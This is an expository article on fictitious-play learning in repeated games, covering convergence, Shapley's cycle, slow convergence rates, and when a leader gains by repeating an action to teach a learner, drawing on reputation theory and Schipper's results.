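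The proof also shows that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the partner plays a best reply to the repeated action after at most h/ε repetitions, rounded up, plus one, and keeps doing so for as long as the repetition continues. Here h is the number of past rounds, and ε is the smallest amount the partner can lose by playing anything other than a best reply to the repeated action.

The players in the stag hunt don't always receive the same payoff, but this counting argument uses only the learner's payoffs. Dividing those payoffs by 4 gives ε = 0.25, so the bound after ten hares is 10/0.25 + 1 = 41, compared with the exact figure of 30. The bound is higher because it assumes that every past round set the stag reply back by 4 points, the full range of payoffs, when each hare set it back by only 3. The added 1 covers the case where the learner breaks a tie in favor of hare.

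Shared payoffs matter for the proposition when the partner has two equally good replies to the repeated action. Repetition favors neither reply, so the earlier history may decide which one the partner plays. If payoffs are shared, the player repeating the action does equally well either way, but otherwise it might not.

Loftin and Oliehoek are mainly interested in a player that does not know how its partner learns. They distinguish partners by what happens after a bad start:

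- A **flexible** partner can be won back within a period that doesn't depend on the history. Several existing learning methods rely on this, because they try out each action for a while and judge it by the results.
- An **open-ended** partner can always be won back, but the time needed may grow with the history. Fictitious play is open-ended but not flexible. In their example, a player uses one action for n rounds and then tries another for n/2 rounds. It earns nothing during the trial, although the second action would eventually earn it the highest possible payoff.
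- A partner with a **grim trigger** stops cooperating forever after one wrong move. If the player doesn't know which of two actions such a partner wants, it can do no better than choose at random and risk losing the partner for good.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test scenarios for AI agents, includes stag-hunt partners that start by hunting stag and switch permanently to hare once others have hunted hare a set number of times, from one to three. These partners also learn from counts, since their behaviour depends only on how many times others have hunted hare. A fictitious-play learner is forgiving because it weighs how often others have hunted hare against how often they have hunted stag.

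The main result of Loftin and Oliehoek's paper, Theorem 4.7, is that forgiveness alone isn't enough. For any number of actions N ≥ 3, there is a game in which every learning method does worse against some open-ended partner than the best single action would have done. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall can be made at least ½ × ((N − 2)/N)², minus an arbitrarily small amount. This bound is about 0.06 for three actions and approaches 0.5 as N grows.

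The proof depends on how long the player persists with an action. If the player eventually settles on one action, the partner can wait until this has probably happened and then start rewarding a different one. If the player never stops switching, the partner can wait to respond each time until the player has persisted for longer than it is likely to. Either way, the player can't tell a partner that needs more time from one that will never respond. A leader that knows it faces fictitious play avoids this problem because it can calculate how long to continue.

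The theorem allows for partners that no computer could simulate. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some learning method would succeed against every open-ended partner that a computer can run. They also suggest assuming that partners adapt only when they have a reason to. If a partner were certain that the other player would never make a wrong move, it would gain nothing from a grim trigger and could use the simpler rule of always cooperating.

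### Repetition as a way to learn the game

*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) shows that a leader who knows how its opponent learns, but not the payoffs, can use repetition to find out which actions beat which. Blum and Dutz study games like rock-paper-scissors, where every round is a win, a loss or a tie, and each action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The leader sees the opponent's actions but never the results. If the leader repeats an action for long enough, the opponent replies with one that beats it, and the leader records that reply.

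Their Observation 8 bounds the number of rounds the leader loses or ties while it learns by doing this for all n actions. If the opponent plays a best reply after seeing the same action c times in a row, the bound is cn + 1. If the number of repetitions needed is b times the number of previous rounds, the bound is b(b + 1)^(n − 1) + 1, which grows exponentially with n because each action needs a run b times as long as all the earlier runs together. The + 1 in both bounds is the round in which the leader sees the reply to the last action.

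A fictitious-play opponent with full memory falls under the second case. In the worst case, the reply that beats the current action would have lost every previous round, while another would have won them all. The gap between their total scores is two points per previous round and closes by at least one point with each repetition. The leader therefore needs twice as many repetitions as there were previous rounds, plus one to break a tie. This gives runs of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, or 14 rounds in total for three actions and 29,525 for ten. The general formula needs b = 3 to cover this opponent, which gives a looser limit of 49 rounds for three actions.

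An opponent that remembers only the last ten rounds is much easier to figure out. The leader can learn its reply to each action by repeating that action ten times, which takes 31 rounds for three actions and 101 for ten. Once the leader knows the replies, it can predict the opponent's choices from the action counts and win nearly every round.

The method fails if repetition doesn't lead the opponent to a best reply. An opponent that always plays the same action reveals nothing about what beats it. Another of Blum and Dutz's example opponents commits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that whatever has happened least often is due to happen next. It counts the leader's actions as fictitious play does, but plays a best reply to the rarest one. Repeating an action makes this opponent less likely to play a best reply to it.

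## What happens when both players learn this way?

If both players use fictitious play, neither plans ahead, but each one's actions still change the other's incentive to deviate. In some games, this leads both players to a good outcome, where they stay. In others, they fail to coordinate in every round, or their actions cycle forever.

### Staying at a strict equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by switching alone. The stag hunt has two strict equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. If two fictitious-play learners play a strict equilibrium in one round, they play it in every later round.

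Each learner's action already has the highest score and is the strict best reply to the other's action, so every round they play this way increases its lead, and they never switch. Game theorists call this absorption, and it happens even when the equilibrium is a bad one. Once two learners have hunted hare together, they will never hunt stag again, although hunting stag together would give each of them a payoff of 4 instead of 3.

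### Three or more learners

With three players, each learner has two others to predict. In the usual version of fictitious play, it counts each player's actions separately and multiplies the frequencies, as if the others acted independently. Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2009), in *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games*, point out that absorption can then fail, even in potential games. In a potential game, a single function gives the change in payoff whenever any one player switches alone. The simplest case is a game in which all players always receive the same payoff, as in their example:

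| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 plays X | Player 3 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **X, X** | 0 | 1 |
| **X, Y** | 1 | −1 |
| **Y, X** | 1 | −100 |
| **Y, Y** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose all three players start with X, and each gets 0. Each would have gotten 1 by switching alone, so in round 2 they all play Y. All three playing Y is a strict equilibrium in which each gets 1, but in round 3, players 1 and 3 go back to X.

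Player 1 has seen each of the others play X once and Y once, so it assigns a probability of one quarter to player 2 playing X while player 3 plays Y. That combination has never occurred, but if it did, player 1 would lose 100 points by playing Y. Its expected payoff is −24.5 from Y and 0.25 from X, so it returns to X. Player 3 does the same for a similar reason. Players 1 and 3 then play X forever while player 2 plays Y, which is another strict equilibrium with a payoff of 1.

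Marden and colleagues study a version in which each learner counts the combinations of actions that the others have played. A reply's score is then the total payoff it would have earned in the rounds actually played, so the two-player argument works again. In the example, player 1 has seen the others play X, X once and Y, Y once. Y would have earned an average of 1 and X an average of −0.5, so player 1 stays with Y, and so do the others.

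Vundurthy and colleagues keep the separate counts and try to restore absorption by placing conditions on the game. While the leader repeats one action, the learners' game must have no ties and one pure equilibrium (the conditions of Lemma 2). It must also be an ordinal potential game, meaning that some function rises whenever one player alone switches to an action that is better for that player. Their Theorem 3 states that the learners then reach the equilibrium in finitely many rounds. The proof treats every switch as an improvement against the other players' current actions. Such improvements can't cycle, so they must end at the equilibrium.

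This argument is sound when there are two learners. A learner switches only if the new reply does better than the old one against the other learner's latest action. The learners in this model move in turn, so the other learner is still playing that action when the switch happens. Both of the paper's multi-player examples have two learners and a leader.

With three learners, a switch need not be an improvement, because the learners are again multiplying frequencies. Suppose the leader repeats one action, and all three learners receive these payoffs:

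| Learners 1 and 2 | Learner 3 plays X | Learner 3 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **X, X** | 0 | 8 |
| **X, Y** | 2 | 9 |
| **Y, X** | 1 | −6 |
| **Y, Y** | 3 | 10 |

This game meets all the conditions, and its only pure equilibrium is Y, Y, Y. If the learners start with X, X, X and then move in turn, they all play Y in round 2. In round 3, learner 1 goes back to X because it expects 4.75 from X and only 2 from Y, since it gives a probability of one quarter to the combination with a payoff of −6. The switch lowers everyone's payoff from 10 to 9. Learner 1 returns to Y for good in round 15. The learners end up at the equilibrium, consistent with the theorem, but the equilibrium isn't absorbing, and the reason they get there isn't clear from the proof.

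### Missing each other in every round

Absorption begins only after the learners play a strict equilibrium, and two learners who move simultaneously may never play one. Suppose each chooses L or R, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. At first, the row player thinks the column player is slightly more likely to choose L, while the column player thinks the row player is slightly more likely to choose R.

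| Round | Row player's counts of L and R | Column player's counts of L and R | Row plays | Column plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 and 1 | 1 and 1.5 | L | R |
| 2 | 1.5 and 2 | 2 and 1.5 | R | L |
| 3 | 2.5 and 2 | 2 and 2.5 | L | R |
| 4 | 2.5 and 3 | 3 and 2.5 | R | L |

Each learner switches to the action the other has just played, and the pattern continues forever. The row player's belief in L goes from 60 percent to 43, then 56, then 45, and both players' beliefs converge to 50 percent. These beliefs match the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses either action with equal probability and they earn 0.5 per round on average. The learners earn nothing, although each expects slightly more than 0.5 in every round.

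The learners keep missing each other only if they switch in the same round every time. If one switched first, their actions would match, and both would repeat those actions from then on. When they start with opposite expectations, they switch together only if their initial leads (0.5 each in the example) round up to the same whole number. If each lead were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the chance of this would be 1 percent. In continuous time, where beliefs move smoothly, the learners almost never keep missing each other. *Fictitious Play in Potential Games* shows that in almost every potential game, and from almost every starting point, continuous-time play converges to a pure equilibrium.

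The problem is less accidental when the learners start out identical. If the game above rewarded different actions instead of matching ones, two learners with the same starting counts would always choose the same action and always earn 0. Moving in turn would solve the problem in both games, since the second learner would take the first one's current action into account.

### Shapley's cycle

Beliefs don't always converge either. Berger recounts that people once hoped they would, until Lloyd Shapley published a counterexample in 1964. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games* (Wu, Mu and Yang, 2024) gives it in a simple form. Each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The row player earns 1 if the numbers match. The column player earns 1 if its number is one higher than the row player's, with 1 counting as one higher than 3. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both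 players choose each number a third of the time.

If both learners start with 1 and break ties in favor of the lower number, play goes as follows:

| Row plays | Column plays | Rounds in a row | Who earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Row |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Column |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Row |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | Column |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | Row |
| 3 | 1 | 17 | Column |
| 1 | 1 | 26 | Row |
| 1 | 2 | 39 | Column |

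In each run, the player earning 1 has no reason to change actions. The other player's score for a better reply rises by one point per round until it overtakes the score for that player's current action. In the run of 17, for example, the column player has switched to 1 after 18 plays of 3 and one of 1. The row player needs to observe 1 another 17 times before matching it looks as good as matching 3.

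The runs keep getting longer because an average takes more rounds to move as the record grows. A run from round 100 to round 150 moves the average only as far as one from round 10 to round 15. In Shapley's game, the beliefs must keep swinging equally far to make the players switch, so each run must lengthen the record by about the same proportion. Eventually, each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before (the exact ratio solves x³ = x² + 1). A cycle has six runs, so each cycle lasts nearly ten times as long as the last.

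The frequencies therefore never settle. *Fictitious play*, a documentation page for the Python game-theory library Nashpy, simulates a game with the same kind of cycle. After 10,000 rounds, the row player has used its three actions 55, 14 and 31 percent of the time.

Rock-paper-scissors also produces increasingly long runs, but its frequencies do converge. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) shows that two learners who both start with the same action and break ties in a fixed order play runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on. Each run is only two rounds longer than the last, so it makes up a smaller share of all rounds played so far and changes the frequencies less. After 900 rounds, each player has used the three actions 280, 300 and 320 times.

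The learners in Shapley's game do better than they would in equilibrium. In each round of the cycle, exactly one of them earns 1, so together they earn 1 per round, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium. Each learner's average payoff eventually moves between about 0.41 and 0.59, always above the equilibrium payoff of 1/3. In the coordination game, beliefs converged but the learners earned less than in equilibrium, so whether beliefs converge is a poor guide to how well the learners do.

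### Where convergence is proved, and what converges

Robinson proved in 1951 that action frequencies converge to equilibrium when two fictitious-play learners play a zero-sum game. Miyasawa extended this result to two-by-two games in 1961. *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2013) explains that his proof was first thought to cover all such games but needs a condition that rules out certain ties. Under the same condition, Berger later proved convergence for two-player games in which one player has only two actions. Monderer and Shapley proved convergence in 1996 for potential games with any number of players.

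Shapley's counterexample has three actions per player, but learning does converge in some games of that size. Wu and colleagues prove convergence in continuous time for three-by-three games in which neither player has a mixture that would make the other indifferent among all three replies. In Shapley's game, both players have such a mixture, which is to choose each action a third of the time.

These results all concern action frequencies, which can converge to an equilibrium even though the players' actual behaviour may never resemble it. Swenson, Kar and Xavier call this weak convergence in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*. In strong convergence, the strategies that players use in each round also approach equilibrium. If the learners play a strict equilibrium once, absorption ensures both kinds of convergence, because they repeat it in every later round. If the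 equilibrium is mixed, a learner using exact best replies plays a single action with certainty whenever that action is the unique best reply, however close its belief is to the equilibrium.

Swenson and colleagues propose a fix in which each learner gradually switches from playing best replies to drawing its actions at random from its own past frequencies. They prove that if the switch is slow enough, both strategies and frequencies converge in zero-sum games, potential games, and games without ties in which one player has two actions. In the coordination game above, learners who reached the mixed equilibrium this way would end up choosing each action with a probability of nearly one half and match about half the time.

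Even the frequencies need not converge to a single point. Some zero-sum games have a region of equilibria, and the theorem guarantees only that the frequencies approach that region. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives conditions under which the frequencies never converge to a point in the region's interior.

### How fast frequencies converge in zero-sum games

The usual measure of distance from equilibrium in a zero-sum game is the duality gap, which is the total the two players could gain per round if each played a best reply to the other's frequencies. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the gap is about 0.044 after 900 rounds and shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

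Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at this rate in every zero-sum game. Robinson's proof guarantees only a much slower rate, with a gap of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) when the players have m and n actions (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022, *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*). At that rate, halving the gap when each player has ten actions could take 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

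Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan disproved one form of the conjecture in 2014. They found games with n actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n), but they had to break each tie in a way chosen to slow the learners down. Later work proved Karlin's rate for those same games when ties are broken in a fixed order.

Wang then disproved the conjecture without relying on ties. In his ten-by-ten game, no ties occur after the first round, yet the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. The learners play one copy for a long stretch, then move to the next. The payoffs linking the copies undo the progress made in the others, so each copy behaves as if it were starting afresh when the learners return to it.

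The rate can be slower still. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct a game for every whole number k ≥ 2 in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first round. Each player has (k + 1)² − 5 actions, which is 20 for k = 4 and 31 for k = 5. So no single rate t^(−c), with c > 0, holds for all zero-sum games. They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and verified the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

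In Abernethy and colleagues' games, the exponent shrinks roughly as 1/√n with the number of actions n. They say it isn't known whether the exponent can shrink as fast as 1/n without relying on the tie-breaking rule, and that there is no general description of the games in which Karlin's rate holds. So far, proofs of that rate cover only diagonal games with positive payoffs and generalized versions of rock-paper-scissors, under certain assumptions about ties and starting points.

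Much of the slowness comes from overshooting. By the time the counts favor switching, the opponent has repeated an action for too long. In continuous time, a learner switches at the right moment. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites a 1998 proof by Christopher Harris that the gap then shrinks as 1/t. Cloud and colleagues get the same rate for rock-paper-scissors played in separate rounds by having each learner add the opponent's predicted next reply to the counts before choosing its own.

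### Exponentially long waits

Another measure of speed is how long it takes before anyone plays an equilibrium action. Brandt and colleagues give a zero-sum game with three actions in which the second action beats the first by 1 and the third beats both by a tiny ε. The only equilibrium is for both players to use the third. If both start with the first action, the second takes a lead of 1 − ε over the third, which then gains only ε per round. With ε at 1/1,024, both learners play the second action 1,023 times before the third catches up. The wait doubles with every extra binary digit in ε, so it is exponential in the length of the game's description. But the learners lose very little by waiting, since switching earlier would have gained either of them only ε per round.

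The delay does more harm in the potential games of Panageas and colleagues, where both players receive the same payoff. In the six-by-six example, the payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 11. From the worst starting point, where the payoff is 1, the learners move through the pairs of actions with payoffs of 2, 3, 4 and so on in order. Each new pair's payoff is only one point higher than the last, but the action that leads to it starts with a score of zero and has to overtake the current action's accumulated score. If every tie delays the next switch, the runs last 1, 2, 7, 28, 141, 846, 5,923, 47,384, 426,457 and 4,264,570 rounds. The learners reach the payoff of 11 after about 4.7 million rounds, or after about 2.6 million if every tie is broken in favor of switching. They spend about 90 percent of that time at a payoff of 10, although one of them could raise both payoffs to 11 by switching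 alone.

Panageas and colleagues prove that in their games the wait grows faster than exponentially with the number of actions, whatever the tie-breaking rule. The wait can be longer still with more players. In *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026), Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues construct n-player potential games with only two actions per player, where getting close to equilibrium takes time doubly exponential in n. They also show that a family of smoother rules, which can mix replies according to their total scores, may need exponentially many rounds even with two players.

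These bounds come from games designed to make fictitious play converge slowly. Brandt and colleagues cite work by Vincent Conitzer showing that in randomly generated games, fictitious play typically approximates an equilibrium well after relatively few rounds.

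## When is it worth repeating an action to teach an opponent?

A leader can repeat an action that has a low payoff at first to get a higher one once the learner has changed its reply. Economists call this strategic teaching. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the leader loses while the learner adapts, how much it gains afterwards, and how much it values later rounds.

### The patience condition

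Suppose that teaching costs the leader L per round for n rounds, compared with leaving things as they are, and then earns it G more per round forever. Suppose also that the leader values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The losses add up to L × (1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) and the gains to G × δⁿ/(1 − δ). The gains are larger when

δⁿ > L / (L + G)

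In the stag hunt, a leader that hunts hare always earns 3. The leader earns 0 while teaching the learner to hunt stag, so L is 3, and earns 4 afterwards, so G is 1. Teaching is therefore worthwhile if δⁿ is above 0.75. A learner with full memory that has seen the leader hunt hare ten times needs to see it hunt stag 30 times, so δ must exceed about 0.990. If the learner's weights are multiplied by 0.8 each round, seeing stag 7 times is enough, and δ need only exceed about 0.960.

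The discount factor can also stand for the probability that the game continues after each round. The two thresholds then correspond to expected game lengths of a little over 100 rounds and about 25 rounds. If the leader knows that the game will last exactly T rounds and values them all equally, repeating the action is worthwhile only if T is greater than n(L + G)/G, which is 120 rounds for n = 30 and 28 for n = 7.

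Against a learner with full memory, a leader loses fewer points by starting to teach early. Each extra time it plays hare first, it must play stag three more times to teach the learner. After 100 hares, teaching would be worthwhile only if δ exceeded 0.999. The leader can also lose points without gaining anything if it stops too early. For example, a leader that gives up after 29 stags has lost 87 points.

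Teaching can also require very little sacrifice. In the two-row game, after seven U's, the leader earns 5 instead of 6 for two rounds of D and then 15 for the next 33 rounds. With L = 1, G = 9 and n = 2, a discount factor of 0.32 is enough to make teaching worthwhile. The gain of 9 is temporary, but a leader with that discount factor puts almost no weight on payoffs 35 rounds later.

### The cheapest path to the target

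The condition above treats the loss per round as fixed. A leader with more than two actions may be able to choose between a short, expensive route to the target and a longer, cheaper one. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, show how to find the best route when both players receive the same payoff. Their learner is a teammate that plays a best reply to the leader's last m actions. It could be an old trading program that a firm relies on but can't modify. In their example, the leader picks the row and the learner picks the column:

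| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The two players have been playing Top and Left, earning 25 each, and the leader wants to reach Bottom and Right, where each earns 40. Suppose the learner remembers only one round. If the leader switches straight to Bottom, it earns 0 once, while the learner is still playing Left, and 40 from then on. If it goes through Middle first, it earns 10, then 33, then 40. Compared with earning 40 in every round, the leader gives up 40 by switching directly and 30 + 7 = 37 by going through Middle, so going through Middle is better.

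If the learner remembers three rounds, it has to see Bottom twice before it leaves Left for Right, so the jump costs 80. On the detour, it moves to Center after two rounds of Middle, and to Right after three rounds of Bottom. This costs 2 × 30 + 3 × 7 = 81, so the jump is now better by a single point. (Stone and colleagues report a margin of 11 points, but for the detour they count the starting round as 25, which is its payoff, instead of 15, which is its cost.)

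They assume that the game lasts long enough for the leader to recover any such loss. If the leader discounts the future, a better route also requires less patience, meaning a lower discount factor δ. With a one-round memory, leaving Top for the jump is worthwhile if δ is above 0.625, while the detour is worthwhile if δ is above about 0.56.

Against an opponent with a one-round memory, the best route never needs to visit the same row or column twice, because the leader could cut out the steps in between. A program can therefore find it quickly. Longer memories are much harder because the program must track every possible recent history. Stone and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. In 30 seconds on a laptop, their program could handle 60 actions per player with a one-round memory, but only four with a five-round memory.

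Detours, where the leader does best by not jumping straight to its final action, are rare in small games and common in larger ones. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random games of each size and counted those with a detour from at least one starting point. Against an opponent with a one-round memory, they found 44 such games with three actions per player and 928 with ten.

If the learner sometimes chooses at random, the leader also has to consider the other payoffs in the row it plays. In one four-by-four game, the leader should aim for the cell worth 100 if the learner picks randomly 30 percent of the time. At 40 percent, it should aim for a cell worth 99 in a row with a higher average. With several teammates, the leader may be unable to reach the best cell. Agmon and Stone (2012), in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*, show that the leader's best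 option may then be to steer the team into a repeating cycle of actions.

### Opponents who suspect a commitment

Economists had studied a similar investment before, with opponents who reason about the leader's motives instead of counting its actions. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider one long-lived player who meets a new opponent in every round. Each opponent plays once and has seen all earlier rounds. The opponents believe there is a small probability, μ, that the long-lived player is a committed type, who always plays the single action it would most like to announce in advance. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, however small μ is, a patient enough long-lived player earns almost as much in every Nash equilibrium as it would from a binding announcement.

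Because the announcement here is a pure strategy, the theorem guarantees about 7 in the two-row game rather than the Stackelberg value of 14.17. A later paper by the same two economists extends the result to mixtures, as long as the opponents also think it possible that the player is a type committed to the mixture.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, gives a short proof. Suppose the long-lived player hunts stag in every round. Each time the opponents see a stag, Bayes' rule divides their previous probability of the committed type by the probability they had given to stag. If they thought stag was 50 percent likely, the probability of the committed type doubles. It can never exceed 1, so the player can surprise its opponents only a limited number of times. The number of rounds in which they expect stag with a probability below q is at most

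ln μ / ln q

In the stag hunt, an opponent hunts stag if it thinks the probability of stag is at least 75 percent. If μ is 1 percent, there can be at most 16 rounds in which an opponent hunts hare. This limit rises by only 8 rounds each time μ becomes ten times smaller, so it is 48 rounds even if μ is one in a million.

*Reputation* (Manea, 2016) turns this into a bound on payoffs by assuming that all the bad rounds come first and pay as little as possible. With at most K bad rounds, the stag hunter's discounted average payoff is at least 4δᴷ. This bound is more than the 3 it could get by hunting hare if δᴷ is above 0.75, which is the earlier patience condition with K in place of n. For K = 16, δ must exceed about 0.982.

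### How a Bayesian differs from a learner that counts

A Bayesian opponent and a fictitious-play learner both come to expect an action that the player keeps repeating. As Wolitzky points out, repetition doesn't have to convince the Bayesian that the player is committed, only that the player will repeat the action. But if the player hunts hare even once, the Bayesian knows that the player is not the type that always hunts stag. If the Bayesian suspects no other committed type, the bound of 16 rounds no longer applies, and the Bayesian may expect hare forever. A fictitious-play learner can always be won back with enough further rounds of stag, because it only counts how often the player has chosen each action.

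A Bayesian opponent is more forgiving if the player's type can change. Wolitzky describes a model by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) in which the type has a small chance of being redrawn each round. At any point in equilibrium play, the player then has the same payoff guarantee as a new player whose μ has been multiplied by that chance. If μ and the chance of a redraw are both 1 percent, the limit in the stag hunt rises from 16 bad rounds to 32.

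A Bayesian's prediction also depends on what it thinks an uncommitted player would do. If it assumes that even an uncommitted player will want a good reputation, it may expect stag from the first round, and then there are no bad rounds. It may also expect the pattern to end. In the chain-store game, an established shop faces a known number of possible competitors, one after another, and can fight each one that enters. If there is a small chance that the shop always fights, the competitors stay out until the last few rounds, when an uncommitted shop has little reason left to protect its reputation. A learner that only counted past fights would not treat those rounds differently.

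The theorem also requires opponents who care only about the current round. A patient opponent could suspect that the leader will hunt stag only until the opponent joins in, and then punish it. The opponent can't rule this out however many times the leader hunts stag, because the leader has never faced an opponent that joined in. A fictitious-play learner doesn't suspect this, since it assumes its own actions don't affect the leader's.

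In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Pei (2022) models a seller who chooses high or low effort in each round and a new Bayesian consumer who decides whether to trust the seller. The consumer knows how often the seller chose each effort level in the last K rounds, but not in what order. There is some chance that the seller is committed to high effort. Pei proves that a patient seller can secure the payoff of a trusted, high-effort seller in every equilibrium by always choosing high effort, even if K is 1. High effort costs a trusted seller less than an untrusted one, so a seller willing to restore its record after choosing low effort would not have chosen low effort. An uncommitted seller therefore breaks a clean record, one with no low effort in it, at most once, and consumers have good reason to trust a clean record.

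With a long memory, these consumers can respond much like a learner that counts actions. Suppose they expect an uncommitted seller to choose low effort once every K rounds. If they see one lapse in the record, they expect another in the current round with a probability of about 1/K. When K is 20, that is 5 percent, which may be too low to make them stop trusting the seller. Pei shows that such lapses can then be part of an equilibrium, so a longer memory can leave consumers worse off.

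### Why a player might not choose to be the learner

Players who could choose how they learn might prefer to teach instead. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2022) proves that players have no incentive to adopt any uncoupled learning rule that leads to Nash equilibrium in all finite games. An uncoupled rule does not use the other player's payoffs. It may use the player's own payoffs and both players' past actions, as fictitious play does.

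"Leads to Nash equilibrium" means that when both players use such rules, they eventually settle on a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Schipper defines the incentive by imagining that each player chooses one rule for all games and receives its long-run average payoff, averaged again over every possible game. A player has an incentive to adopt a rule if no other rule would earn more against the other player's rule.

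The proof needs only two small games. In the first, two firms choose how much to produce. The leader picks the row, and its payoff comes first:

| | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| **Medium** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **High** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Medium is better for the leader whatever the learner does, so in the only equilibrium both choose Medium and earn 13. The second game is identical except that the leader gets 17 from playing High against Low and 14 from playing High against Medium. High is always better for the leader in this game, and in the only equilibrium the leader plays High and the learner plays Low.

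The learner's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled learner can tell them apart only by what the leader does. If the leader plays the first game exactly as it would play the second, the learner has to end up at Low. The leader then earns 15 instead of 13, while the learner's payoff falls from 13 to 7. The same argument works for all games with payoffs close to these, so the leader's overall average rises. A gain in one game alone would not change an average over infinitely many.

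In the first game, a fictitious-play learner that breaks ties in the leader's favor switches to Low once High makes up half of the leader's past actions. After ten rounds at equilibrium, the leader must therefore play High for ten rounds, earning 9 per round instead of 13, before it can earn 15. With L = 4, G = 2 and n = 10, repeating High is worthwhile if δ exceeds about 0.960.

Schipper also shows that in almost every game with a pure equilibrium, the leader can secure the payoff from its best pure announcement. It does this by playing as if it were in another game, where the learner has the same payoffs but the leader's best announcement is also its dominant action. Averaged over all games, this payoff is strictly more than the leader would earn by using an equilibrium-finding rule itself. Schipper's *Strategic Control of Myopic Best Reply in Repeated Games* (2011) studies the best way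 to teach a learner that replies only to the last action. A 2019 article by Schipper does the same for games where raising one player's action always pushes the other's best reply in the same direction.

The teacher doesn't need to know the learner's payoffs at the start, as long as the learner remembers a fixed number of rounds and its rule for choosing actions doesn't change over time. The teacher can pretend to have one set of payoffs after another, observe how the learner replies to each, and then pick the pretence that serves it best. To do this, the teacher needs a longer memory than the learner's.

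### What the theorem leaves open

Fictitious play doesn't lead to equilibrium in every finite game (Shapley's cycle is a counterexample), so the theorem in its broadest form doesn't cover it. But the result still holds for two-by-two games alone or potential games alone, where fictitious play usually converges. Two fictitious-play learners would also reach the equilibrium in both games used in the proof.

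The theorem has exceptions for games in which players gain little from teaching. One is common-interest games, such as the stag hunt, in which one outcome is better for both players than every other. Schipper shows that these games have an uncoupled rule that players would want to adopt, because it always leads them to the best outcome, so they have nothing to gain from teaching. Fictitious play is not such a rule, since it can get stuck with both players hunting hare. A second exception is games that players can solve by discarding actions that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

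The theorem also need not hold for rules that use both players' payoffs. For example, a player could compute an equilibrium from the payoffs and play its part whatever the other player does, so no one could teach it anything. The theorem concerns long-run averages, and Schipper extends it to discounted payoffs only in the limit as δ approaches 1, so an impatient player might still be content to learn.

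The theorem also does not imply that everyone should teach. The payoffs in the first game are rounded profits from a textbook market in which the price is 10.9 minus the total output and each unit costs 0.1. High is an output of 5.4. If both firms could choose High and both tried to teach, the price would fall to the unit cost of 0.1 and neither would make any profit.

In *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following in repeated games*, Knobbout and Vreeswijk (2011) propose that a player should teach first, then start following if its average payoff isn't close enough to its goal after a set time. They describe one of the settings as a measure of stubbornness, because the player can never be certain that its opponent won't learn. They also give a game in which teaching is impossible because the learner receives 0 whatever happens, so all the coefficients in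 its incentive to deviate are zero.

### One teacher among many learners

Schipper's argument applies to two players who meet in every round, and he doesn't know how to extend it to a population of players on each side. Learning theorists have often excluded teaching by assuming a large, anonymous population, where influencing future opponents isn't worth a lower payoff now.

The effect of population size depends on what the learners observe. Suppose a leader meets N learners in rotation, and each learner counts only the actions in its own rounds. The leader must then repeat the action n times against each learner, so its losses last for N × n rounds. In the stag hunt with n = 30 and ten learners, that is 300 rounds, and δ must exceed 0.999. If every learner sees every round, 30 rounds are enough for any number of learners. Fudenberg and Levine's long-lived player can benefit from its reputation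 with an endless series of new opponents because they all see the same record.

When the learners also play each other, most of what they see comes from other learners. In a large population of hare hunters, one player who always hunts stag accounts for only a tiny share of the actions each learner sees. But a learner who switches to stag also changes what its later partners see. Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal Experience*, studies this contagion by adding a single rational player to a large population of fictitious-play learners. He finds that the rational player sometimes has an incentive to give up some payoff now to influence later play, and that in two-by-two games the process favors the risk-dominant equilibrium.

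Suppose everyone is hunting hare, players meet in random pairs each round, and each learner remembers its last three encounters. If hunting hare yields 1 instead of 3, a learner needs to expect stag only 25 percent of the time to hunt it, so stag is risk-dominant, and seeing it once in three encounters is enough. A learner that meets the rational player hunts stag in its next three encounters, which leads its partners to hunt stag too. The number of stag hunters nearly doubles every round at first, so doubling the population delays the change by only about one round.

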